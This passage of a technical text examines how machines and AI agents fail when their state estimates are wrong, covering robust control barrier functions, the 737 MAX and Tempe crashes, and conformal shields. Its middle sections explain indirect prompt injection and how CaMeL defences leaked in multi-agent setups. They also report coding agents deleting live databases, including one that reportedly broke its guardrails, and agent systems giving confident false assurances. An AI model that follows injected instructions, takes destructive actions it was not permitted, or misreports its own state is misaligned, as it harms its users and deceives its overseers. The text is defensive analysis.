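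The car could hardly have detected the delay from the range readings. At ten readings a second, the true gap and the false one both shrink by 1.5 m between readings, which matches the speedometer exactly. The delay shows up only when the car brakes, because the range readings then reflect the higher speed of 0.2 s earlier. At full braking, the speed implied by the readings differs from the speedometer by 1.6 m/s, but by then the car has already started braking too late.

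With a time stamp, the software can correct for the delay. It multiplies the age of the reading by the speed and subtracts the result from the measured distance, which accounts for the missing 3 m. Finding the bias requires a second sensor or an object at a known distance. If the car has neither, its designers can still add a margin, provided they know how large the error can get.

### Turning an error bound into a margin

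For the car, the margin is simple. The barrier function h was the actual gap minus the required gap. If the estimated gap is wrong by at most ε metres, the true h is at least the estimated h minus ε, so the ceiling on acceleration becomes:

acceleration ≤ (α × (estimated h − ε) − speed) / (reaction time + speed / braking)

With ε at 5 m and α at 0.5 per second, a car at 15 m/s must stop accelerating at an estimated 56.6 m instead of 51.6 m. At an estimated 40 m, it must brake at 3.5 m/s² or harder, compared with 2.4 m/s² under the original condition. The bound can also vary with speed. Here it could be 2 m plus 0.2 s times the speed, which comes to 5 m at 15 m/s and 3 m at 5 m/s.

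Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derived the general version. For many machines, the rate of change of h has two parts:

rate of change of h = A(s) + B(s) × a

A(s) is how fast h would change if the controller did nothing, and B(s) is how strongly the action a affects it. The ordinary barrier condition at the true state s is then:

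A(s) + B(s) × a + α × h(s) ≥ 0

The controller can only evaluate the left-hand side at its estimate ŝ. It also knows that s lies within a distance ε of ŝ. So the question is how much the left-hand side could change over that distance. Suppose that for each unit of distance A changes by at most K₁, α × h by at most K₂ and B by at most K₃. In the worst case all three changes reduce the left-hand side, which then falls by ε × (K₁ + K₂ + K₃ × |a|). The true condition must therefore hold if the estimated one holds with that much to spare:

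A(ŝ) + B(ŝ) × a + α × h(ŝ) ≥ ε × (K₁ + K₂ + K₃ × |a|)

This is the measurement-robust barrier condition, which reduces to the ordinary barrier condition when ε is zero. The last term grows with the size of the action because a controller that misjudges the effect of its actions can do more harm with a larger one. If only the car's gap is uncertain, K₁ and K₃ are zero and K₂ equals α, which gives the formula for the car.

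Dean and colleagues show that some action will satisfy the condition only if ε is smaller than at least one of two quantities, |B| / K₃ or (A + α × h) / (K₁ + K₂), both evaluated at the estimate. Either the controls' effect must be larger than the uncertainty about it, or the machine must be staying safe on its own by some margin. This assumes that the controls can apply as much force as necessary, which real motors can't.

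They tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to stay close to upright. When they offset its measured tilt by a constant 0.2 (presumably radians, about 11 degrees), the Segway left the safe set under an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside under the robust one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 images estimated the tilt from a camera. The largest error in that safe run was 0.201, slightly above the bound of 0.2 that the controller assumed.

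### When nobody knows the bound

That tiny overrun points to the main practical difficulty, which is that the guarantee requires a bound on the error in every state the machine may enter. Dean and colleagues note that machine-learning analyses tend to report average errors instead. They partly address this with a simplified model in which the error in a state falls as more training images are taken near it. Engineers would then collect most of their images where the machine can tolerate the least error. In practice, engineers also often let the controller violate the condition at a penalty, so that it always has an available action. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this version may not enforce safety.

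*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) describes a controller that can be designed without a bound on the error. Its margin is γ₁ × |B| + γ₂ × |B|², where the designer chooses the settings γ₁ and γ₂. If the error is small, the machine stays in its safe set. If the error is larger, the machine may leave the set, but up to a certain error size it goes only a limited distance outside. The designer still needs a bound on the error to work out which case applies and how far the machine could stray. Raising the settings also has drawbacks. In one simulation, a robot with high settings and a small error stayed near the middle of a corridor and barely followed its route. Very high settings can also reduce the error a machine can tolerate, because the controller starts to react too strongly to tiny changes in the estimate.

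*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared several of these methods on a simulated quadrotor drone, with 1,000 runs for each method and error level. With an ordinary barrier function, 0.1% of runs were unsafe at an error level of 0.1 and 17.7% at 0.3. With Nanayakkara and colleagues' method, no runs were unsafe at 0.1, and either 15.5% or 3.8% were unsafe at 0.3, depending on the method's settings.

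Another approach is to choose an action that is safe in every state the machine might be in. It had no unsafe drone runs at either level, but on a simpler task it was slow and often indecisive. If an obstacle is straight ahead, some of the possible positions call for steering left and others for steering right. Rober and colleagues therefore assume the worst case for A + α × h but trust the estimate for B. Their method had no unsafe runs, and users can check afterwards whether trusting B was justified. They also trained a neural network to imitate the method with less caution. The network had no unsafe runs either, but it has no safety proof.

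They then tried the network on a four-legged robot that navigated by its own motion sensors. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways bias of 15 cm. It got past two obstacles in seven of ten trials with an ordinary barrier function and in all ten with the network. The team knew about both errors in advance and had set the error bound to cover them. The trials are good evidence that the margin works when the bound is right, but a robot in an unfamiliar house would still need a way to find that bound.

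A large margin may also require more than the motors or brakes can deliver. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a safety proof that covers both these actuator limits and estimation error.

### A sensor that can be wrong by any amount

A safety margin doesn't help if a sensor can be wrong by any amount. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep. Beyond a certain angle a wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one per flight.

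On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it back up more than 20 times. On the Ethiopian flight, the reading jumped to about 75 degrees. Wings typically stall at around 15 degrees, so a margin wide enough to absorb either error would have stopped MCAS from ever acting. The protective function was itself the hazard, because it responded as designed for a plane close to a stall when the plane was nowhere near one.

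The other sensor gave a much lower reading throughout. Boeing's revised software compares the two readings and keeps MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limits MCAS to one push per event and keeps that push weak enough for the pilots to overcome by pulling back.

Two sensors can reveal that one is wrong but not which. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, worked out what an agent can still know in such cases. They assume that an attacker, or a fault, controls up to k sensors and can make them read anything. Their mathematics applies to noise-free systems with linear equations of motion, and the answer depends on how many sensors the system could do without:

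- If the agent could still work out its state after losing any 2k sensors, only one state fits the data, and the agent can recover it. With three range sensors and one liar, this amounts to a majority vote.
- If it could cope with losing any k sensors but not any 2k, a finite number of states fit. With two range sensors and one liar, there are two possible gaps.
- If it could not cope even with losing k, infinitely many states may fit, and the attack may be undetectable.

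In the middle case, the agent can look for an action that is safe in every state consistent with its readings. A car whose sensors report 21.6 m and 16.6 m can brake as if the shorter distance were correct. The 737 MAX had no such option, because pushing the nose down is dangerous if the low angle-of-attack reading is correct, and failing to push it down may be dangerous if the high one is. Switching MCAS off and leaving the response to the pilots was probably the best remaining choice.

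In their later work on drones, Tan and colleagues also allow for ordinary noise, so each possible state becomes a small region of possible states. If no command is safe for all the regions, their drone stops and hovers. They say it is hard to verify in advance when a safe command will exist. The method also needs a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls, because an attacker who controls all of them can feed the drone any readings they choose.

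### Old results and hidden instructions

Late data also affects software agents. Suppose an agent checks a calendar, finds Tuesday at ten free, spends a few minutes on other work and then books the slot. Somebody else may have taken it in the meantime. A car's designers can calculate how far the car travels during a delay and allow a margin for it, but a calendar may stay the same for a week or change completely in a second, so a margin doesn't work. Instead, the agent can read the calendar again just before booking, or the calendar service can reject any change based on an out-of-date version. The surrounding program can also timestamp every tool result so that the agent can tell old results from new ones in its decision state.

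Forged data is the more serious problem. An email or web page can contain text that tells the agent to do something its user never asked for. The model receives this text in the same stream as the user's request, and may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

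*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) argues that agents' exposure to adversaries is a consequence of how they work and can't be fixed like an ordinary bug. Boyd's OODA loop was based on the assumption that pilots could trust their instruments. Pilots tried to get "inside" an enemy's loop by deciding faster than the enemy could. An agent that reads the web lets adversaries inside its loop by design, because they write some of what it observes. It can't stop reading the web, because that is where the useful information is. Making models more accurate won't help, because a model can understand a page perfectly and still act on what an attacker wrote there.

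A language model processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and Raghavan and Schneier argue that nothing in the sequence reliably marks which tokens have the authority to give orders. Attackers can copy the markers that developers put around untrusted text, and if developers tell the model to rank some instructions above others, attackers can claim the higher rank. A summary of a conversation that contains a hidden instruction may carry the instruction forward, and deleting the history loses everything else the agent had learned. Raghavan and Schneier conclude that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs", and that designers can make an agent any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

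Their contrast with physical sensors is slightly overstated, since attackers can feed a drone forged satellite signals. Still, anyone can send an email, while forging a satellite signal takes equipment and usually some proximity to the target.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Computers once had a similar weakness. Attackers could slip a program into memory meant for data and get the machine to run it, until operating systems began marking areas of memory as either data or runnable code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that language models have no widely adopted equivalent of this marking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open research problem.

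CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to avoid the problem by building the separation outside the model. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. One model receives the request and the list of tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program to find the file, have it summarised and send the summary to the colleague. Another model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program. If the notes contain an order to send the file to a stranger, the interpreter doesn't carry it out, because the program has no such step.

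The interpreter also tracks where each piece of data came from and can check it against a policy before each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach. A sandbox that allows email would also allow an email containing stolen data.

Raghavan and Schneier dismiss using separate models, arguing that it doubles the attack surface. This seems too quick, since in CaMeL the model that reads untrusted text can't act on it. CaMeL's designers in effect accept the claim that a model can't reliably tell instructions from data, and they built the system so that it doesn't have to.

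The separation can still fail when agents work in teams. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated, and one sent messages. The coordinator put the database summary inside its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated all of it as coming from its user. An order hidden in the database caused the messaging agent to email the applicants' details to an outside address. Their fix gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

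They measured how often attacks succeeded, with 949 attempts for each model and type of protection:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

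Most of the measured benefit comes from two older models. Flash Lite probably resisted because it failed at most tasks, including the attacker's. GPT-5.5 resisted these attacks without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity. In a large public competition, people adapted their attacks to the target and found some that worked against every frontier model tested. CaMeL's protection matters more against such attackers because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

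On a set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the strongest two. Most of the losses occur because the model must write its program before it has seen any data, which is also what provides the protection. If a file mentions a second file that the task also needs, an ordinary agent opens the second file, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its program allowed for that.

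Writing the program in advance can also hide a sensing failure. In several runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a close match instead. The agent in charge carried on with the wrong data because its program had no step to check it.

Other designs accept weaker protection in exchange for a smaller loss of performance. *ATrust* (2026) reports reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, from 50.2% to 3.6%, while performance without an attack fell by only 1.7%. That trade-off may be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but a success rate of about one attack in 28 is far too high for an agent that can make bank transfers.

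Even a perfect separation wouldn't stop data from influencing an agent's decisions. When a CaMeL agent is asked to choose a supplier, instructions on a supplier's web page can't make it send money, but the page still influences the choice. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. The agent has to read the data to decide, so whoever writes the data can sway a ranking or a review score without giving any instructions.

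## Interpretation failures

In an interpretation failure, the agent draws the wrong conclusion from good signals. Its state estimate ŝ differs from the true state s even though every sensor works, so cleaning the camera or adding a second one may not help.

The agent may misclassify an object, for instance by labelling a parked lorry as moving. It may also lose track of what has already happened. *Towards Safe World Models* gives the example of a robot that forgets an obstacle once something hides it, and then predicts a clear path. The agent may also be wrong about what others will do next, as when it rules out a turn that another driver might well make. These mistakes are more likely in situations missing from the training data, which rarely cover every kind of weather, lighting and human behaviour. The agent may be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, in which case the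 safety policy cannot use its confidence to detect mistakes.

### A stationary obstacle that seems to be driving away

The car from the earlier example is again travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and needs 21.6 m to stop. This time it measures the gap perfectly, but its software takes the obstacle for a vehicle moving away at 10 m/s. A real vehicle at that speed could not stop dead. Even braking at 8 m/s² it would roll on for another 6.3 m, and a rule for following traffic counts those metres as extra room:

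required gap = 21.6 m − 10² / (2 × 8) m = 15.3 m

The obstacle does not roll on, so the car starts to react 6.3 m too late. Even if it then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, the speed that the software wrongly gave the obstacle. The same is true of any mistaken speed u up to the car's own, because the rule allows for u² / (2 × braking) metres that don't exist, and a car that is short of that much room hits at u. If the software estimates that the obstacle is moving at 15 m/s, the car hits it without braking at all.

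The five-metre margin that covered the faulty range sensor would not cover this error, because a wrong label can change the required gap by many metres even when the measured distance is accurate. Averaging also helps less than it does with noise, because a network that mislabels an object in one camera frame will probably mislabel it in the next, nearly identical frame.

Planning can worsen the effects of prediction errors. A planner compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick actions whose predictions are too optimistic. *Towards Safe World Models* notes this tendency in systems that plan with learned models. Because of it, random prediction errors don't cancel out.

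Designers could avoid the error in this example by treating everything straight ahead as stationary. The car would then always keep a gap of 21.6 m, which is less than the 30 m it would leave under the two-second rule taught to human drivers. Objects beside the road are harder to handle. The car has to predict whether a pedestrian on the pavement will step out, and leaving more distance behind the vehicle in front does not help with that. If the car had to be able to stop for anyone stepping out five metres ahead, it could never exceed 5.8 m/s (21 km/h) on a street with people on the pavement.

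The software could have caught the mistake about the obstacle's speed. At ten readings a second, the gap shrinks by 1.5 m between readings, but would shrink by only 0.5 m if the obstacle were moving away at 10 m/s. To make that comparison, the software has to keep earlier readings.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car fitted with an automated driving system developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's logs to reconstruct how it had interpreted its sensor data about her.

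| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
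| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her in good time, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The problem was how it predicted paths. It combined each object's previous positions with a goal typical of its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. But whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its previous positions. An object labeled unknown also had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary.

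Her successive positions would have shown somebody walking steadily across the road. But each time her label changed, the system started again with a single position and no direction of travel. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane like other traffic. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds, it classed her as stationary and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

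At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 m from the impact point and travelling at 20 m/s. Uber had limited both how hard and how abruptly the system could brake. With those limits and half a second to react, the car needed roughly 52 m to stop. By the same calculation, between two and three seconds before impact it reached the point where it could no longer stop in time. It therefore left its safe set more than a second before its software detected any danger.

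The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down while a television show streamed on her phone. After the delay, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it was designed not to brake at full force merely to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (17 m/s).

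The hold used up distance the car needed for braking. The speeds in the NTSB's table put the car about 22 m away when the hold began. Police estimated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 m. Immediate full braking could therefore have come close to stopping the car, but the system's own limits did not allow it. Volvo also simulated its built-in emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off while it was driving the car. With it active, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

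Uber's designers had worried that the system would misinterpret its surroundings and see hazards that weren't there, but their remedy made it deadlier for the system to miss a real hazard. The remedy also relied on an attentive operator. The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor oversight of its operators, had contributed to the operator's long distraction. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

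### Silent failure

Most software failures produce a visible sign, such as a crash or a disconnected sensor. Or's review of runtime authorization (checking each action before a machine carries it out) calls a failure without such a sign a "silent failure". The system keeps running and appears confident, but acts on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world.

The review also formally defines a silent failure as a case where the check approves an action that it would have rejected had it known the true state, or approves an action on evidence too weak to justify approval, or both. Because of the second condition, a silent failure need not cause harm. A robot that drives through an aisle it can't see properly has failed silently even if the aisle turns out to be empty. Such cases are worth counting because the same robot will eventually drive into an aisle that is occupied.

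The review describes a warehouse robot whose out-of-date map shows an aisle as clear when a pallet is blocking part of it, so the planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle. A filter for harmful instructions approves "move to the target pallet" because the instruction contains nothing harmful. The motor controller accepts the speed command because the speed would be safe if the map were right. Neither check tests the map, so adding more checks of this kind wouldn't help.

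Software agents can themselves produce false reassurance. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) classified 22 silent incidents in one language-model agent system in everyday use. In four of them, the model turned corrupted context into confident false statements, so for hours or days users saw what looked like evidence that all was well.

### The wrong database and the old record

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who blogs as alexeyondata, described an interpretation failure in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform keeps a list of what it manages in a state file, which is in effect its state estimate. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated his live systems as nonexistent and started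 building duplicates. He noticed, stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent worked, Grigorev copied an archive from his old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the older one. It then proposed to delete everything listed in the file with a single Terraform command, calling this "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates individually. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. But the older file listed the live systems, so the command deleted a database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon restored the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account.

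Terraform deleted exactly what its file listed. The file was old, but it described the live systems well enough for Terraform to destroy them. The error was believing that the file listed the duplicates. A safety margin can't prevent this kind of mistake, because a database is either live or not. A rule against deleting live data wouldn't have helped either if the agent had applied it with the same false belief.

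The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database may have made a similar mistake. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), it was trying to fix a credential mismatch. But it had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked, so misinterpretation can't be the whole explanation.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often agents choose the wrong target. They wrote 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting a stale branch of a project, and 32 sets of instructions for each task. The instructions varied in how clearly they identified the action, the target and the danger, while the files and tools stayed the same. When the instructions named the target exactly, agents affected a wrong target in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest descriptions, such as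 "the old one", they did so in 75.1%. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from the surrounding files and acted on it without asking which one the user meant.

Some of this was unavoidable, since nobody can reliably identify "the old one" among several candidates. The safe response was to stop and ask, but the agents still acted in about 60% of runs with the vaguest target. They acted about as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The models were fairly small, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, and stronger models may ask more often.

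An agent can also mistake an outdated fact for a current one. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 long conversation histories in which a later remark invalidates an earlier one without contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The tests measured whether the model noticed the change, resisted a question that assumed the old fact, and used the new fact unprompted, for instance when planning the week's commute. The best model got 55.2% right overall.

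An agent may retrieve the current fact and still not use it. In the hardest tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system retrieved the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Timestamps help only partly, because facts go out of date at different rates. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) points out that a share price may need refreshing within seconds, while a list of United Nations members can last for a year.

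A safety policy might instead require the model to report the current state of its environment before it acts, but that report may be wrong. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested whether small models could tell the current state of a lock from a history in which commands might have switched it since someone last wrote its state down. It graded the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true case than to a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 0.99 when the written value was still current and 0.28 when it was outdated, which is worse than guessing because the model tended to repeat the old value. Its answers were therefore least reliable just after a change, when the policy would need them most, and even a correct answer did not ensure a safe action.

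### What confidence can tell a safety policy

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. A calibrated agent should complete about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. A safety policy could then set a confidence threshold and send any task below it to a person.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent wrote a fix, a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct.

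| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

With AUROC this close to 0.5, the reviewers could barely tell correct fixes from failed ones. Telling them to hunt for bugs reduced the share of failed fixes that got an estimate of at least 70%, from 72% in a standard review to 45%. A policy with its threshold at 70% would still have approved nearly half of the failures. Newer models may do better.

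Calibration is also easier to repair than the ability to tell success from failure. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates using its known results, which reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, to a nearly perfect 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so a fix that looked safer than another still does. An agent that gave every task a 35% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated on this test, but a policy couldn't use its estimates to choose between tasks.

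Asking several models does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Before starting, the three models estimated their chances of success. In 87% of cases they agreed on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Training can improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of a task. The model's calibration error on simulated household tasks fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell whether a particular attempt was going wrong.

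This is useful for deciding which jobs to hand to a person from the start, but less so for a shield, which must evaluate the next action in an attempt already under way. Part of the apparent skill can also come from simple clues. In separate tests on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the number of steps and the output length matched or beat the trained model's confidence in two of three environments. The confidence still carried some information after Hathidara removed the effect of those clues.

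### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs measures how far an input lies from the training data and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold. A safety policy can use this flag as a warning that the agent's accuracy in testing may no longer apply. As Or notes, the detector doesn't show whether a particular action is safe or what the agent should do instead. For example, a car decorated for a carnival looks unfamiliar, but other drivers can follow it safely.

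The detector can also miss errors made on familiar inputs. Deleting duplicate servers is routine, and nothing in Grigorev's command would have looked unusual. The mistake was about which servers the file listed.

False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. If it checks ten camera frames a second and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. A car that braked hard each time would endanger the traffic behind it, so designers have to raise the threshold, require several flags in a row or choose a milder response, such as slowing down. At 15 m/s, though, a car that waits half a second to confirm a flag travels another 7.5 m before it responds.

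A flag also helps only if the policy treats it as a reason for caution. At Tempe, the label "other" was a rough signal that the system could not identify the object. The system treated the object as stationary and, unless it was directly in the car's path, did not count it as a possible obstacle. A more cautious rule would have allowed for movement in any plausible direction and slowed the car until the software could identify the object more confidently.

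## Shields that allow for wrong state estimates

When a car can't identify an object, a cautious rule allows for every direction the object might move. A shield can similarly check an action against every state the agent might plausibly be in, rather than against a single estimate. For a continuous quantity such as distance, this leads to the safety margins that protect against sensor error. For an agent that is always in one of several distinct states, designers usually start with a shield that assumes the true state is known and adapt it to handle uncertainty.

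### How risk builds up over many steps

The shield of Scarbro and colleagues allows an action only if its risk is at most λ. If perception is perfect and the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

This bound grows quickly because the agent may take a new risk of up to λ at every step. Over 30 steps it is about 0.26 for λ = 0.01 and 0.96 for λ = 0.1. To keep the bound below 1%, a designer would have to set λ to about 0.0003.

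Making the shield look further ahead does not improve the bound. For example, a robot can either wait, which is perfectly safe, or take a shortcut that has a 1% chance of a crash. The shield's risk calculation is based on the best choices afterwards, which here means waiting, so the calculated risk of the shortcut is 1% however far ahead the shield looks. With λ = 0.01, the shield permits the shortcut every time. A robot that tries it 30 times has a 26% chance of crashing, which is exactly the bound.

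The condition that the agent never gets stuck is also hard to meet. Suppose λ is 0.1, and an action leads to a state with no risk 5% of the time and otherwise to a state where even the best action has a risk of 10.5%. The overall risk is 0.95 × 10.5%, just under 10%, so the shield permits the action. But 95% of the time, the agent reaches a state where the shield blocks every action. Scarbro and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that there is no general limit on how likely a shielded agent is to get stuck. Designers can rule this out with a non-blocking shield, which *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as one whose permitted actions always lead to states where it still permits at least one action.

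Some earlier shields avoided stuck states by always permitting the safest available action and comparing the others with it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that these shields don't limit the total risk. In the paper's example, an agent passes through three stages. The last has an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster, and in each of the first two the agent can choose an action that adds another 10% chance. Either choice raises the remaining risk from 10% to 19%, so a shield that permits any action that less than doubles the risk permits both. An agent that takes both has a 27% chance of disaster, although it could have kept the risk at 10%.

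Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can enforce a limit on total risk without sometimes interfering with a controller that already respects the limit. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A controller that would take the fatal exit in only one of the rooms respects the limit, but a controller that would take it in both always destroys the robot. The shield observes only the room the robot is in, so it cannot distinguish these controllers. To enforce the limit, it must block the fatal exit in at least one room, which interferes with a controller that would take the fatal exit only in that room.

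One solution is to decide in advance which risky choices to permit, for example by allowing the fatal exit only in the left room. Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually from records of what the agent tries to do, adding a choice only if the total risk stays within the limit. They can add choices only between runs, because updating the shield during a run can let unsafe controllers through.

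### When the shield has only an estimate

The bound no longer holds when the shield checks actions against an estimated state, because the risk in that state can be very different from the risk in the true state.

In Scarbro and colleagues' taxiing model, the plane carries out the chosen action 90% of the time. Wind or actuator errors cause it to carry out each of the other two actions 5% of the time. Suppose the plane is at the left edge of the taxiway, pointing straight ahead, but the neural network estimates that it is at the right edge. From the right edge, a left turn has a 5% chance of taking the plane off the taxiway on the next step, so a shield that looks one step ahead with λ = 0.1 permits it. But the plane is actually at the left edge, where the same turn has a 90% chance of taking it off the taxiway.

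Even rare mistakes matter over a long run. If the network makes an error like this on one image in 100, independently each time, the chance of at least one such error in 30 steps is 26%.

### The conformal shield

To allow for wrong state estimates, Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single guess with a set of guesses. The designer chooses the probability that the set contains the truth, which is called the coverage.

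The designer first calibrates the network on images it was not trained on, each with a known true state. Each image gets a score that is higher the worse the network did, such as one minus the probability the network gave to the true state. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks a cut-off. For 95% coverage with m images, the standard rule, set out in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), takes the score at position 0.95 × (m + 1), rounded up. With 825 images, the cut-off is the 785th score.

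The rule depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that a new image is no different in kind from the calibration images. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 826 scores, so the probability that it is among the lowest 785 is 785/826, or just over 95%. The rule requires no assumption about how the network works.

In operation, the system computes the score each possible state would get if it were the true one, and keeps the set of states whose scores are at or below the cut-off. This set may contain one state if the image is sharp, or several if it is blurred. The shield then permits only the actions that the original shield would permit in every state in the set. If the set contains the true state, any permitted action has a risk of at most λ in that state.

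The set of possible states may leave no permitted action. Suppose an image shows that the plane is at the left edge of the taxiway but leaves it unclear whether the nose points left or right. If it points left, the plane must turn right at once to stay on the taxiway. If it already points right, another right turn would rotate the plane too far, which also counts as a failure. No action is acceptable in both states, so the shield permits none, even though the original shield would have permitted an action in either state alone.

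### The taxiing experiment

Scarbro and colleagues tested the conformal shield in a simulator, using a small wheeled robot in place of the plane. They placed the robot at random points on a taxiway and collected 5,500 camera images. They used 60% of the images for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. The network had to classify each image into one of 15 states, each combining one of five positions across the taxiway with one of three headings.

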